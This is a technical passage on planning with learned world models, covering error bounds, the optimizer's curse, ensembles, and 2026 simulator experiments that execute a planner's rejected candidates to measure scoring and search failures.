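Reward errors add up in proportion to the horizon, while transition errors add up in proportion to its square, because an early mistake affects every later step. With e_r = 0, e_p = 0.01 and R = 1, the gap is at most 0.1 out of a maximum return of 5 (2%) for a horizon of 5, and at most 12.25 out of 50 (about a quarter) for a horizon of 50.

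An example adapted from Zhu and colleagues comes close to this bound. A machine earns nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step, but each step has a 1% chance of a breakdown that ends all reward. The model leaves out breakdowns, so over 50 steps it overstates the return by about 10.5.

The remaining difference between 10.5 and 12.25 arises because the bound counts some errors twice. A machine that has already broken down cannot lose the same reward again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much probability the real and predicted futures still share. After t steps that is at least (1 − e_p)ᵗ, so with e_r = 0 the gap is at most

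$$
R\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl[1-(1-e_p)^t\bigr],
$$

which the breakdown example reaches exactly. The correction matters most for agents that look far ahead. For an agent that multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, the possible return is 100. The usual bound then allows an error of 99, and Lobel and Parr's allows 49.7.

The same reasoning applies to guardrails. If the real and predicted futures share at least (1 − e_p)ᴴ of their probability after H transitions, a plan that never breaks a guardrail in the model's rollouts can still break it in up to 1 − (1 − e_p)ᴴ of real runs. The table uses e_p = 0.01 and R = 1.

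| Horizon H | Usual bound on the error in the return | Largest possible error | Real runs that may break a guardrail no rollout breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 50 | 12.25 | 10.5 | 39% |
| 201 | 201 | 114 | 87% |

These figures are worst cases, and many real systems tolerate errors. But a better proof cannot improve the figures. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that progress has to come from training models differently.

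Establishing e_p for a real world model is hard because the limit has to hold in every state the plan might reach, and a test set measures only the average error on logged situations. Total variation also penalises small errors heavily when a model makes a single definite prediction. If such a model places a cup one millimetre from where it lands, the two outcomes have no probability in common, so e_p is 1 and the bound is useless. Zhu and colleagues give an alternative that measures the distance between the predicted and real states. It requires the value of a state to change gradually with the state. This is reasonable for a cup in the middle of a table, but a cup at the edge can fall if it is moved by a millimetre.

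A wrong prediction does harm only if it leads to a worse choice. If the planner finds the plan with the highest predicted return, its regret is at most the prediction error on the truly best plan plus the error on the plan it chose. The limit on regret is therefore twice the limit on the gap, or about 21 of 50 in the breakdown setting. Zhu and colleagues show that the limit on regret must include both errors. Suppose two actions are worth 0.2 and 0, and the model predicts 0.1 for both. Each prediction is off by 0.1, but a planner that picks the second action loses 0.2.

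*SAFER* (2026), which concerns planning for self-driving cars, points out that only these two plans matter. The model can be badly wrong about every other candidate without adding to the regret. But an engineer doesn't know in advance which two plans they are, and the planner's choice depends on the errors.

### Why rollouts drift away from the data

Engineers usually train a world model to predict the next state from a real state. But after the first step of a rollout, the model's input is its own previous prediction. If that prediction is unlike anything in the training data, training has not determined what the model will predict from it.

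In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie (2017) demonstrates this with a simple video game. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. The player loses 1 point per shot, gains 10 for a hit, and gains 10 more if the hit is in line with the bullseye. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving when it is in the centre of its target. The model therefore can't predict where that bullseye will go next, but it can predict everything else perfectly.

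This handicap can undermine planning, even though a player can score well without hitting a single bullseye. Talvitie takes the model with the lowest possible one-step error and runs it on its own output. The second image contains a bullseye in an impossible arrangement. No real game produces such an image, so the model's next prediction contains further errors, which make the following image even stranger. After a few steps, the model predicts that whole targets will probably vanish, so a planner that uses it has no targets to aim at.

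The simulation lemma's bound assumes that each error can lose all the remaining reward, and the model in this game comes close to that worst case. Talvitie describes a second model that makes the same mistakes on real images but loses less reward, because it returns to sensible predictions when given an impossible image. The two models score the same on a test of one-step accuracy on real images, but only the second is useful for planning.

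Talvitie trains a model of the second type by running it alongside the real game with the same actions. The model receives its own previous prediction as input and learns to predict the next real image. Talvitie proves that the model's error on this task limits the error in predicted returns more tightly than ordinary one-step error does. The proof assumes a deterministic world and rollouts whose actions don't depend on the state.

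The method can penalise a correct model when the world is random. Suppose a coin is flipped once and then stays as it landed. The real coin shows heads, while a perfect model happens to sample tails. The model then correctly predicts that its coin will stay tails, but the training target is heads, so training counts the prediction as an error.

### Short rollouts and ensembles

The bound grows roughly with the square of the rollout length, which suggests keeping rollouts short. With e_p = 0.01, the error in the predicted return is at most 1 in total for ten separate rollouts of 5 steps, compared with 12.25 for one rollout of 50 steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) made short rollouts the basis of a widely used training method. The method starts each rollout from a state recorded in the real world, runs the model for a few steps, and trains a policy on the results.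 A planner that uses MPC gets a similar benefit from replanning.

Janner and colleagues' theory did not at first support their method, which uses short model rollouts. Their bound was best for rollouts of length zero, which means not using the model at all, because it assumed that a model gets worse at a fixed, pessimistic rate as the agent's behaviour departs from the behaviour that produced the data. They then measured the rate and found that it was lower for models trained on more data. With the measured rate, the bound is best for short rollouts, provided that the model's error is low enough. The case for short rollouts thus rests partly on measurements that may differ for another machine or data set.

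Short rollouts also bring back the problems of a short horizon, such as the car that detects the wall too late, unless the planner has a good estimate of what happens after the last predicted state.

Janner and colleagues also use an ensemble, several networks that each learn from a different random resample of the data. The networks' predictions should agree where data are plentiful but tend to differ where data are scarce, because little constrains them there. Disagreement can therefore serve as a warning. Janner and colleagues report that short rollouts and an ensemble were together enough to prevent model exploitation in their experiments.

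Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, object to using one rollout length for all situations. They call uniform accuracy "a fallacy that collapses at the latest when extrapolating". Their method ends each rollout when the ensemble's networks disagree by more than a threshold, so rollouts run longer in familiar situations. Their proof of improvement applies to the region where the model's real error is small. Nobody can compute that region, so the method instead uses the one where the networks agree.

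This substitution is the weak point because the networks share an architecture, a training method and largely the same data, so they can extrapolate in the same wrong way. If all the recordings show a robot arm pushing empty cups, every network may predict, with almost no disagreement, that a full cup will slide just as smoothly. An arm acting on that prediction may tip the cup over. Agreement among the networks is good evidence that they have learned the same thing from the data, but weaker evidence that what they learned holds outside it.

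Planners often subtract a penalty from a plan's score when the models in an ensemble disagree about it, which steers the search back towards familiar actions. But the penalised score is still an estimate, and the search now favours plans whose score is overestimated and on which the models disagree too little to reflect the error.

Nor does a test on one kind of behaviour say much about another. Suppose an engineer has verified the model on one policy, and the planner's choices differ from that policy's with probability at most δ at each step. When the horizon is short enough for Hδ to stay below 1, Zhu and colleagues' result adds

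$$
R\,\delta\,\frac{H(H+1)(H+2)}{6}
$$

to the limit on the error. With δ = 0.01 and R = 1, that is 0.35 of a possible 5 for a horizon of 5. For a horizon of 50 it is 221 of a possible 50, so the guarantee is empty. For actions that never occur in the test data, Zhu and colleagues say that reusing the old result has no justification at all.

### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described an error they named the optimizer's curse, which appears even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose a manager estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the chosen project will usually turn out worse than its estimate, because an estimate that is too high is more likely to be the highest.

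The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares two candidates. Let w be the candidate with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Write v for a true value and ṽ for an estimate. Then

$$
\tilde v_w-v_w\;\ge\;\tilde v_b-v_b ,
$$

because ṽ_w is at least as large as ṽ_b, and v_w is no larger than v_b. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and b does not depend on them. The left-hand side is the manager's disappointment, so on average it cannot be below zero.

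Its size depends on the number of candidates. If they are all equally good and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s, the average disappointment is 0.85s for 3 candidates and 1.54s for 10. For a large number N, it is at most

$$
s\sqrt{2\ln N},
$$

which is 3.0s for 100 candidates and 4.3s for 9,000. The exact averages are slightly lower, about 2.5s and 3.8s.

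*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) applies the result to planning with visual world models. The planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) with 300 samples in each of 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 action sequences per plan. The paper proves that if the planner picks the lowest-cost candidate from a fixed set, its regret is on average at most twice the expression above. More search increases the chance that the candidates include a good plan, but also the chance that an error in scoring will rank a bad plan above it.

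The same effect applies to a hard guardrail. Suppose the arm reaching across the table has 9,000 short paths and one long detour. Every short path would come 10 centimetres too close to the person's hand, and the detour is safe. The model's errors in predicting the distance are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The chance that the model wrongly predicts that any one short path is safe is about 0.04%, so an engineer who tested it on randomly chosen paths would find the guardrail check almost perfectly reliable. But the chance of at least one such error is about 98% across 9,000 short paths, compared with about 4% across 100. When such an error occurs, the planner takes a short path, because it is shorter than the detour and satisfies the guardrail in the model.

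The square-root formula depends on several assumptions, and a real planner breaks some of them.

- The candidates are equally good. When they differ, the best one often wins on merit and the disappointment shrinks. According to Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the average for three candidates falls from 0.85s to 0.54s when their true values lie one s apart, and to 0.07s when they lie three s apart. The original paper had printed 0.22s and zero, so the curse is more persistent than it first appeared.
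- The errors are independent of each other. An error that all candidates share, such as a camera that makes every path look 2 centimetres longer, changes no choice. Similar action sequences also tend to have similar errors, which makes 9,000 samples count as fewer.
- The errors average zero and have the same size everywhere. In a learned model they tend to be larger away from the training data. As *SAFER* argues, maximising draws the choice towards candidates that the data do not cover.
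- The candidate set is fixed before anyone sees the scores. CEM breaks this assumption on purpose, since it draws each new batch near the previous winners, including any that won because of errors.

Some of these departures weaken the curse and others strengthen it, so the formula is neither an upper nor a lower bound for CEM. Jia and colleagues treat it as a prediction to test by experiment. Ordinary tests of a learned score may miss the problem. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) finds that held-out checks did not detect the exploitation it measured.

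Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. The planner starts with a prior belief about how good plans usually are and pulls each estimate towards it, more strongly when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose plans are usually worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Plan A has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2, and plan B has an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. Bayes' rule reduces A's estimate to 0.6 and B's to 1.2, so the planner should choose B.

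If the prior and the error sizes are right, the expected disappointment is zero. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities would come from. For a world model, the error sizes would have to come from something like an ensemble, and they would be least reliable for the unfamiliar plans that need the largest correction. If every plan has the same prior and the same error size, the correction lowers the value the planner predicts for its chosen plan but doesn't change which plan it chooses.

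### Accuracy and good decisions

A more accurate model usually helps, but Zhu and colleagues prove with two small examples that an agent can decide badly with an accurate model and well with an inaccurate one.

An agent might have to choose between two actions that could win a prize. The first wins with probability 50%, and the model estimates this correctly. The second wins with probability 49.5%, but the model's estimate is 50.5%. The model is off by one percentage point on one action, so the planner picks the worse action. An error of any size can cause the same mistake if the actions' real probabilities are close enough.

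A single such reversal loses the agent little, here half a percent of the prize, because a planner that maximises predicted return cannot lose more than the two prediction errors combined. Other decision rules lack this limit. Zhu and colleagues describe a rule for three actions that really earn 0, 0 and c. The rule picks the second action if the model predicts any reward for the first, and otherwise picks the third. An error of a billionth in the first action's predicted reward can therefore make the agent lose all of c.

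In the second example, the next state has two parts. The model exactly predicts the part that determines the reward, but always gets the other part wrong, which affects nothing. The real and predicted states never match, so the transition error is 1, the maximum. Even so, the model predicts the right return for every policy and so ranks all the policies correctly.

*Value equivalence* is the general name for this kind of success. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) starts from the Bellman update, the step that adds the immediate reward to the average value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. The paper argues that a model with limited capacity should use it on what affects these updates, and that this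 principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such a model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the task.

A value-equivalent model is efficient, but a guardrail can constrain only what the model represents. A model trained to predict only how quickly parcels arrive could be value equivalent for delivery but useless for a rule about people's hands added later. The equivalence covers only the functions in the chosen set, so the designers have to include every guardrail in that set from the start.

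*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the practical problem. Engineers train the model to make the recorded data likely, then use it to obtain a high reward, and doing well at the first does not guarantee doing well at the second. In their survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report that research has often found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) describe in *Mismatched No More* how this can happen. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or behave in a way that never exposes the errors of a poor one. They propose training the model and the policy together on a single objective that is a lower bound on the real return.

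If the model predicts that plan A will earn more than plan B, A is really better whenever the predicted advantage exceeds the largest possible errors on the two plans combined. In the setting with a 1% transition error, the advantage has to exceed about 0.2 for a horizon of 5 and about 21 for a horizon of 50. The same model can therefore be accurate enough for one choice but not for another in the same situation. Zhu and colleagues use this comparison in a rule that accepts a model's suggestion only when its advantage is large enough.

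### Telling a bad model from a bad planner

When an agent that plans with a world model does badly, its developers want to know what to repair. Perhaps the model predicted the wrong outcome. Perhaps the planner overlooked a good option that the model could have evaluated correctly. Zhu and colleagues measure the two parts by imagining the same planner with a perfect model:

$$
\underbrace{J^*-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{total loss}}
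=\underbrace{J^*-J(\pi^\circ)}_{\text{loss due to the planner}}
+\underbrace{J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{loss due to the model}} .
$$

Here J* is the best possible return, π̂ is what the planner does with the learned model, and π° is what it would do with a perfect one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of watching the agent is enough to work out the two parts.

Two steps of action are enough for the proof. Suppose a robot stands in front of three doors and earns 100 points if it reaches a room with a prize. The left door always leads to an empty room, and the right door always leads to the prize. The middle door leads to the prize with probability 1 − λ/100, where λ is a number between 0 and 100 that the developers do not know. The learned model predicts an empty room behind every door. The planner compares only the left and middle doors, and picks the left if they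 tie.

With this model the two doors tie, so the robot goes left and finds an empty room, as the model predicted. It does the same in every run, whatever λ is. The best possible return is 100, so the robot always falls 100 points short, but the cause of the shortfall depends on λ.

| λ | Chance of a prize behind the middle door | Return with a perfect model | Loss due to the model | Loss due to the planner |
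|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A better model would solve the whole problem if λ is 0, but would achieve nothing if λ is 100, because the planner then never considers the right door. The logs are identical in both cases, so developers can do no better than chance at telling them apart. If they have to estimate the planner's share of the loss, no method has a smaller worst-case error than always guessing 50, which may be wrong by 50.

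The missing information is entirely about doors that the robot never tries, so knowing the planner's code and every parameter of the model doesn't help, and neither does inspecting the planner's search. Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to planners that estimate each option from a limited number of random rollouts, and in their example every imagined rollout earns nothing in every version of the world. The model also predicts the results of the robot's actual behaviour perfectly, since the left room is always empty.

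The theorem describes a worst case, and developers often have other evidence, such as data from an earlier agent that tried more actions. They can also intervene by opening the middle door repeatedly, which would reveal λ. If they can give the planner the true dynamics, as they can in a simulator, they can measure both parts of the loss directly. With about 1,000 runs each of the planner with the learned model, the same planner with the true dynamics, and a reference policy known to be nearly optimal, they can estimate each part to within about 10% of the largest possible return, with 95% confidence. For the planner's share, the margin of error grows by the amount the reference policy falls short of the optimum. On a real machine, somebody has to try the actions that the planner has been avoiding, and the guardrail may exist to prevent some of them.

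## Experiments that carry out the imagined plans

Because of the optimizer's curse, a planner will probably often choose a plan whose score overstates how well it will work. An ordinary run can't show how often this happens, because only the chosen plan is carried out. Researchers have to carry out the rejected plans too, each from exactly the same starting state. They use simulators for this, since a real robot can't return to the same state thousands of times. In 2026 several groups executed a planner's candidates one by one in simulators and compared the outcomes with the scores.

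### Executing every candidate

DINO-WM and JEPA-WM are publicly released world models that work on encoded camera images. The planner scores a sequence of actions by the squared distance between the predicted final state and the encoded image of the goal. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested both models on simulated tasks. In PointMaze, the agent drives a ball through a U-shaped maze. In Wall, it has to reach another room through the only door. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle.

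The planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) and looks 30 simulator steps ahead. Zhang and Li ran it with a small search of 320 sequences per plan and with the search setting released with the models, which uses 9,000. In each of 144 episodes per task, they restored the starting state for every candidate from the last round of the search and carried the candidate out. The table gives the results for JEPA-WM, in per cent.

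| Task and search | Some final candidate succeeds | Best-scored one succeeds | Random one succeeds | One plan, no replanning | With replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze, released | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T, released | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall, small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
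| Wall, released | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

With the small search on PointMaze, the planner found a working plan in 130 of the 144 episodes, but the best-scored plan worked in only 81. In one episode, the best-scored plan had a predicted distance of 0.614 and missed the goal, while a plan with a predicted distance of 0.627 reached it.

With the released search, the best-scored candidate did no better than one drawn at random. The score is still useful because it alone guides the search, and the success rate of a random final candidate rose from 34.0% to 76.9% as the search grew. But after 30 rounds, using the score to choose among the final candidates adds little. In 82 of the PointMaze episodes, some final candidates reached the goal and others missed it. In those episodes, the best-scored candidate succeeded 72.0% of the time and a random one 74.1%.

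The planner carries out the mean of the elites, a sequence it has never scored. Carrying out this mean instead of the best-scored candidate raised or lowered the success rate by up to 7 percentage points.

### Normalised regret

Success rates ignore how far a failed plan ended from the goal, so Zhang and Li also measure regret. Let J(c) be the distance from the goal at which candidate c really ends, divided by the largest distance that counts as success. A candidate succeeds if J is below 1. In episode i, let ĉ be the best-scored candidate, J* the lowest J of any candidate, and J̄ the average. The normalised regret is

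$$
\mathrm{NR}=\frac{\sum_i \bigl(J_i(\hat c_i)-J_i^*\bigr)}{\sum_i \bigl(\bar J_i-J_i^*\bigr)} .
$$

Normalised regret is 0 if the score always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does as well as a random pick. Suppose four candidates end at 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 4, where lower is better. Their average is 2, so a random pick has an expected regret of 1.5. If the score picks the second candidate, its regret is 1 and the normalised regret is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

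The next table gives the normalised regret of JEPA-WM's score with the small search. It adds a fourth task, from the robotics benchmark Metaworld, in which a robot arm moves its gripper to a point behind a wall. For the last column, Zhang and Li replaced the predicted final state with the encoded image of the state the candidate actually reached.

| Task | First round of search | Last round | Last round, scored on real outcomes |
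|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Push-T | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Wall | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Metaworld | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

On three of the four tasks, the score ranks candidates clearly less accurately in the last round of the search than in the first. According to Zhang and Li, this happens because the search has already discarded the candidates that the score could distinguish, and the remaining ones differ mainly in ways the score captures badly. A guardrail that relies on the same predictions would have the same problem.

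The final column separates two of the conditions for a guarantee, an accurate model and a score that measures the right thing. Using real outcomes instead of predictions removes most of the regret on PointMaze, so prediction errors caused most of it, but removes very little on Push-T. Even with a perfect world model, the Push-T planner would choose badly among its final candidates, because the distance between encoded images is a poor measure of whether the block is in place.

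### What a success rate measures

With replanning, JEPA-WM solves about 90% of PointMaze episodes under either search. Those success rates don't show that choosing by score misses more than a third of the available successes under one search, or that the final choice by score is no better than chance under the other.

Wider search and replanning both help make up for the score's shortcomings. On Push-T, the wider search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. On PointMaze, replanning with the small search succeeded more often than a single plan chosen from 9,000 sequences, even though it scored at most 1,920 per episode, so the fresh observations must have helped. On Push-T, the benefit of replanning came from the extra searching. When Zhang and Li chose a single plan from the same total of 1,920 sequences, it succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 for replanning.

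The overall success rate is a good measure of whether the ball reaches the goal. It is much weaker evidence that a planner avoids harm because it never selects a harmful plan. That claim is about each selection, and replanning can make up for a bad selection only if the damage is reversible. Replanning can bring back a ball that has rolled past its goal, but it can't undo the injury after a robot arm has struck someone's hand.

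A better scorer does not always help the planner either. Zhang and Li trained a new scorer for PointMaze that halved the regret on a fixed set of candidates. The planner succeeded in 33 of 48 episodes with the original score, 28 when the new scorer reranked the final candidates, and 21 when the new scorer guided the whole search. Part of the reason was that the new scorer judged plans by the ball's velocity as well as its position. In most of the episodes that it lost, its plan ended closer to the goal by this combined measure but no closer in position.

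### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner can fail because it never tried a good plan, or because it tried bad plans and scored one of them too well. Jia and colleagues tell these apart using tasks with a known solution, usually the actions from a demonstration that produced the goal image. They score the known solution with the planner's own cost function. If its cost is lower than that of every candidate they recorded from the search, the planner would have chosen the solution over those candidates if it had tried it, so they call this a search failure. Otherwise, they call it a scoring failure.

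In one Push-T task, the known solution had a cost of 0.091, while the best recorded candidate had a cost of 0.33. In most failures on this task, the known solution likewise had a lower cost than the best recorded candidate.

| Environment | World model | Failures | Search failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
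| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (simulated kitchen) | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 | 0 |

This agrees with Zhang and Li's results for the small search, in which planners on Push-T and Wall failed mostly because no final candidate worked. The labels depend on which solution and which candidates Jia and colleagues compared, and when a failure is labeled a scoring failure, the search may also have missed other good plans.

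On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues then tested whether the cost or the prediction was at fault. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen executed plan that succeeded has a lower cost than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counting as half. A perfect cost gives 1 and a coin flip gives 0.5. With DINO-WM, the AUROC was 0.94 when they computed the cost from the image the simulator actually reached, and 0.54 when they computed it from the predicted image. The fault was therefore in the predictions, which lacked the information the cost needed to distinguish successful plans from failed ones.

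The contrast was sharper between plans for the same task, which are the only plans a planner compares. In pairs of one successful and one failed plan, the successful plan had the lower cost 98% of the time when cost was computed from real outcomes, but only 25% of the time when it was computed from predicted outcomes. Many of the failed plans were in the comparison because CEM had picked them for their low predicted cost, which probably explains why the 25% is below chance. The typical predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real cost was zero, and 0.32 for CEM's choices. In all 68 tasks where CEM's lowest-cost candidate failed, its real cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. In one task, the model predicted that a door would be open, but it stayed half open.

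Zhang and Li found that even ranking Metaworld candidates by their real outcomes worked poorly, with a normalised regret of 0.83. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result because the tasks differ. In Zhang and Li's tasks, none of the planner's candidates could reach the goal within 30 steps. Jia and colleagues cut their tasks down until a solution fitted into the plan, since rankings are reliable only when the goal lies within the imagined horizon (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*).

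### When more search helps

A larger search should help if most failures are search failures, but if most are scoring failures, it mainly gives the planner more overrated plans to choose from. Jia and colleagues predicted this pattern and tested it with a search four times as large. On Push-T, the larger search solved 70 of 96 tasks with either model, up from 62 for DINO-WM and 68 for JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, successes out of 112 fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, though that rise could be chance.

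The costs are more informative than the success counts. On Push-T, the real cost tended to fall more in tasks where the larger search lowered the predicted cost more, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.24 for the two models. On Metaworld, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02. The predicted cost fell in nearly every Metaworld task, but this did not indicate whether the real outcome had improved.

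A larger CEM run also samples different regions, so Jia and colleagues repeated the test with fixed sets of executed candidates. On Push-T, 73% of the tasks had a working plan among 900 candidates, and the model chose one in 69%. On Metaworld, 95% of the tasks had a working plan among 30 excerpts from demonstrations. Choosing at random solved 45% of the tasks, and choosing with the model solved 50% or 52%. Choosing by the same cost computed on real outcomes solved about 80%.

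The kind of failure that dominates can change even when the environment stays the same. Jia and colleagues kept Push-T and the planner unchanged and stored the predictor's parameters with less and less precision. With DINO-WM, the share of failures caused by scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits. So even if more search helps one version of a model, it may not help a compressed version on the same task.

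### Averaging instead of choosing

If a world model ranks good plans poorly, it may be better to act without it. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 demonstration excerpts whose starting and final hand positions best matched the task. Carrying out the excerpt with the lowest predicted cost solved 84 tasks with DINO-WM as the world model and 87 with JEPA-WM. Starting a CEM search from the excerpts solved 92 with DINO-WM and 89 with JEPA-WM. Carrying out the plain average of the 30 excerpts, without a world model, solved 127.

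A short calculation explains how averaging can win. Suppose that w* is a sequence of actions that solves the task, and that each excerpt equals w* plus an error b common to all of them plus a random deviation of its own with covariance Σ. Near the solution, let the real cost of a sequence w be (w − w*)ᵀQ(w − w*), where the matrix Q expresses how much each kind of error matters. The expected cost is then

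$$
b^\top Q b+\operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma)\ \text{ for one excerpt},\qquad
b^\top Q b+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma)}{K}\ \text{ for the average of } K .
$$

Averaging 30 excerpts removes 29/30 of the cost that comes from the random deviations. A model that chose by real cost could do even better by finding an excerpt whose deviation cancels b. Choosing almost at random gives the cost of a single excerpt.

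The calculation assumes that the demonstrations all scatter around one solution. On Wall, the demonstrations pass through the door at different times, so their average hits the wall. The average solved 3 of 64 tasks, while a search that started from the excerpts solved 59. On Push-T, the average solved 44 of 96 tasks, compared with 80 and 79 for that search.

Averaging also relied on a retrieval step that used the position where the hand should end up. Without that information, it solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. Much of its lead over the search came from placing the hand correctly when both methods had moved the object to the right place. When only the object's position counted, its lead over the search was small enough to be chance. But it still beat the model's own choice among the same 30 excerpts on that measure, solving 33 or 34 tasks that the model's choice failed and failing 3 that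 the model's choice solved. The comparison is good evidence that the model chose badly, but weaker evidence that averaging is a good way to control a robot.

### Convincing videos and poor decisions

Some world models generate video, so a seemingly easy way to check a plan is to see whether the imagined future looks right. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, tested this check in simulated physics, on simulated robot arms and with recordings of a real robot. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

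In one example, an arm had to move its red tip to a target. One model produced a sharp video of the tip reaching the target, but the arm missed when it carried out the action. A second model, which Kim and colleagues had corrected, produced a blurred video with a faint double of the arm, and the planner used that model to find the best available action.

The wider measurements support the example. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a standard measure of how closely a video matches the true one pixel by pixel. On a simulated table-top task, PSNR had almost no correlation with regret (−0.03) among the decisions of any one trained model. The 22% of decisions with the best PSNR had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The model with the more realistic videos overall had about three times the regret of the corrected one. Kim and colleagues propose a certificate based on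 the model's error and on how well the data cover each action, as an alternative to inspecting the video.

Coverage also determined whether more search helped. Kim and colleagues varied how often the training clips departed from a default action. When 5% of clips did, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 reduced the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, the same increase in search took regret from 0.75 to 0.77. In that case, adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips of the usual behaviour reduced it to 0.38.

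A generated video can mislead by showing a believable future that doesn't follow from the action. *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in video generators trained on web footage. In unfamiliar surroundings, the generators sometimes continued the scene in a familiar way regardless of the action. A planner can't compare two actions if the model generates much the same video for both.

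Testing a model against its own predictions doesn't expose this fault. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to infer which action was taken between two successive states. For some world models, a network trained on imagined states did very well on other imagined states but failed on real ones. Those models' rollouts contained a consistent mark of each action that was absent from the real world.

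World-In-World tests whether world models that generate video help an agent that acts, observes and replans. In most of the tests, a vision-language model proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the vision-language model chooses one. The best world models raised the agent's accuracy at recognising partly hidden objects from 50.3% to 64.8%, and its success at finding the place shown in a photograph from 35.4% to 46.5%. In robotic manipulation, success rose only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 episodes. With a weaker starting policy, it rose from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the benefit depends heavily on what proposes the plans.

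Across models, success in the recognition task correlated only weakly with visual quality. It correlated more strongly with controllability, which is how well the predicted view matched what the agent saw after the action. Further training on recordings of actions and their results raised one generator's recognition score from 58.3% to 62.6%. Because controllability correlates with success, it can help a developer choose between models, but it can't be used to check a plan before the agent acts, since computing it requires the real view.

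More simulation also helped in this task. When Zhang and colleagues increased the average number of imagined futures per episode from 3 to 11, one model's success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. The candidate actions came from a vision-language model that proposes sensible moves, so the search had fewer odd actions to exploit than a search over raw motor commands would.

### Keeping the search near the data

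If scoring errors grow as actions get further from the training data, a planner might avoid them by considering only actions similar to those in the data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example of planning without this restriction. In a Push-T task, the model predicted a cost of 4.75 for the expert's actions. CEM lowered the predicted cost to 4.40 while moving steadily away from the expert's actions, until its strongest command was 2.3 times as large as the expert's.

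Their planner starts from actions suggested by a network trained on recorded data, clips commands to the permitted range, and adds a second test of whether the predicted final state matches the goal. With the same world model, average success over four simulated tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. The planner changes several things at once and also uses a numerical description of the goal, so the gain doesn't isolate the benefit of staying near the data.

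*WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search more directly. An operator moved a robot arm at random for about four hours, pushing objects. From these recordings, the researchers trained a video world model and a sampler that proposes actions like those in the recordings. The planner builds a tree of possible futures from the sampler's proposals, so the world model mostly has to predict the results of movements like those in its training data. A second planner then uses MPC to follow the chosen path, carrying out 0.4 seconds of movement before taking a new observation.

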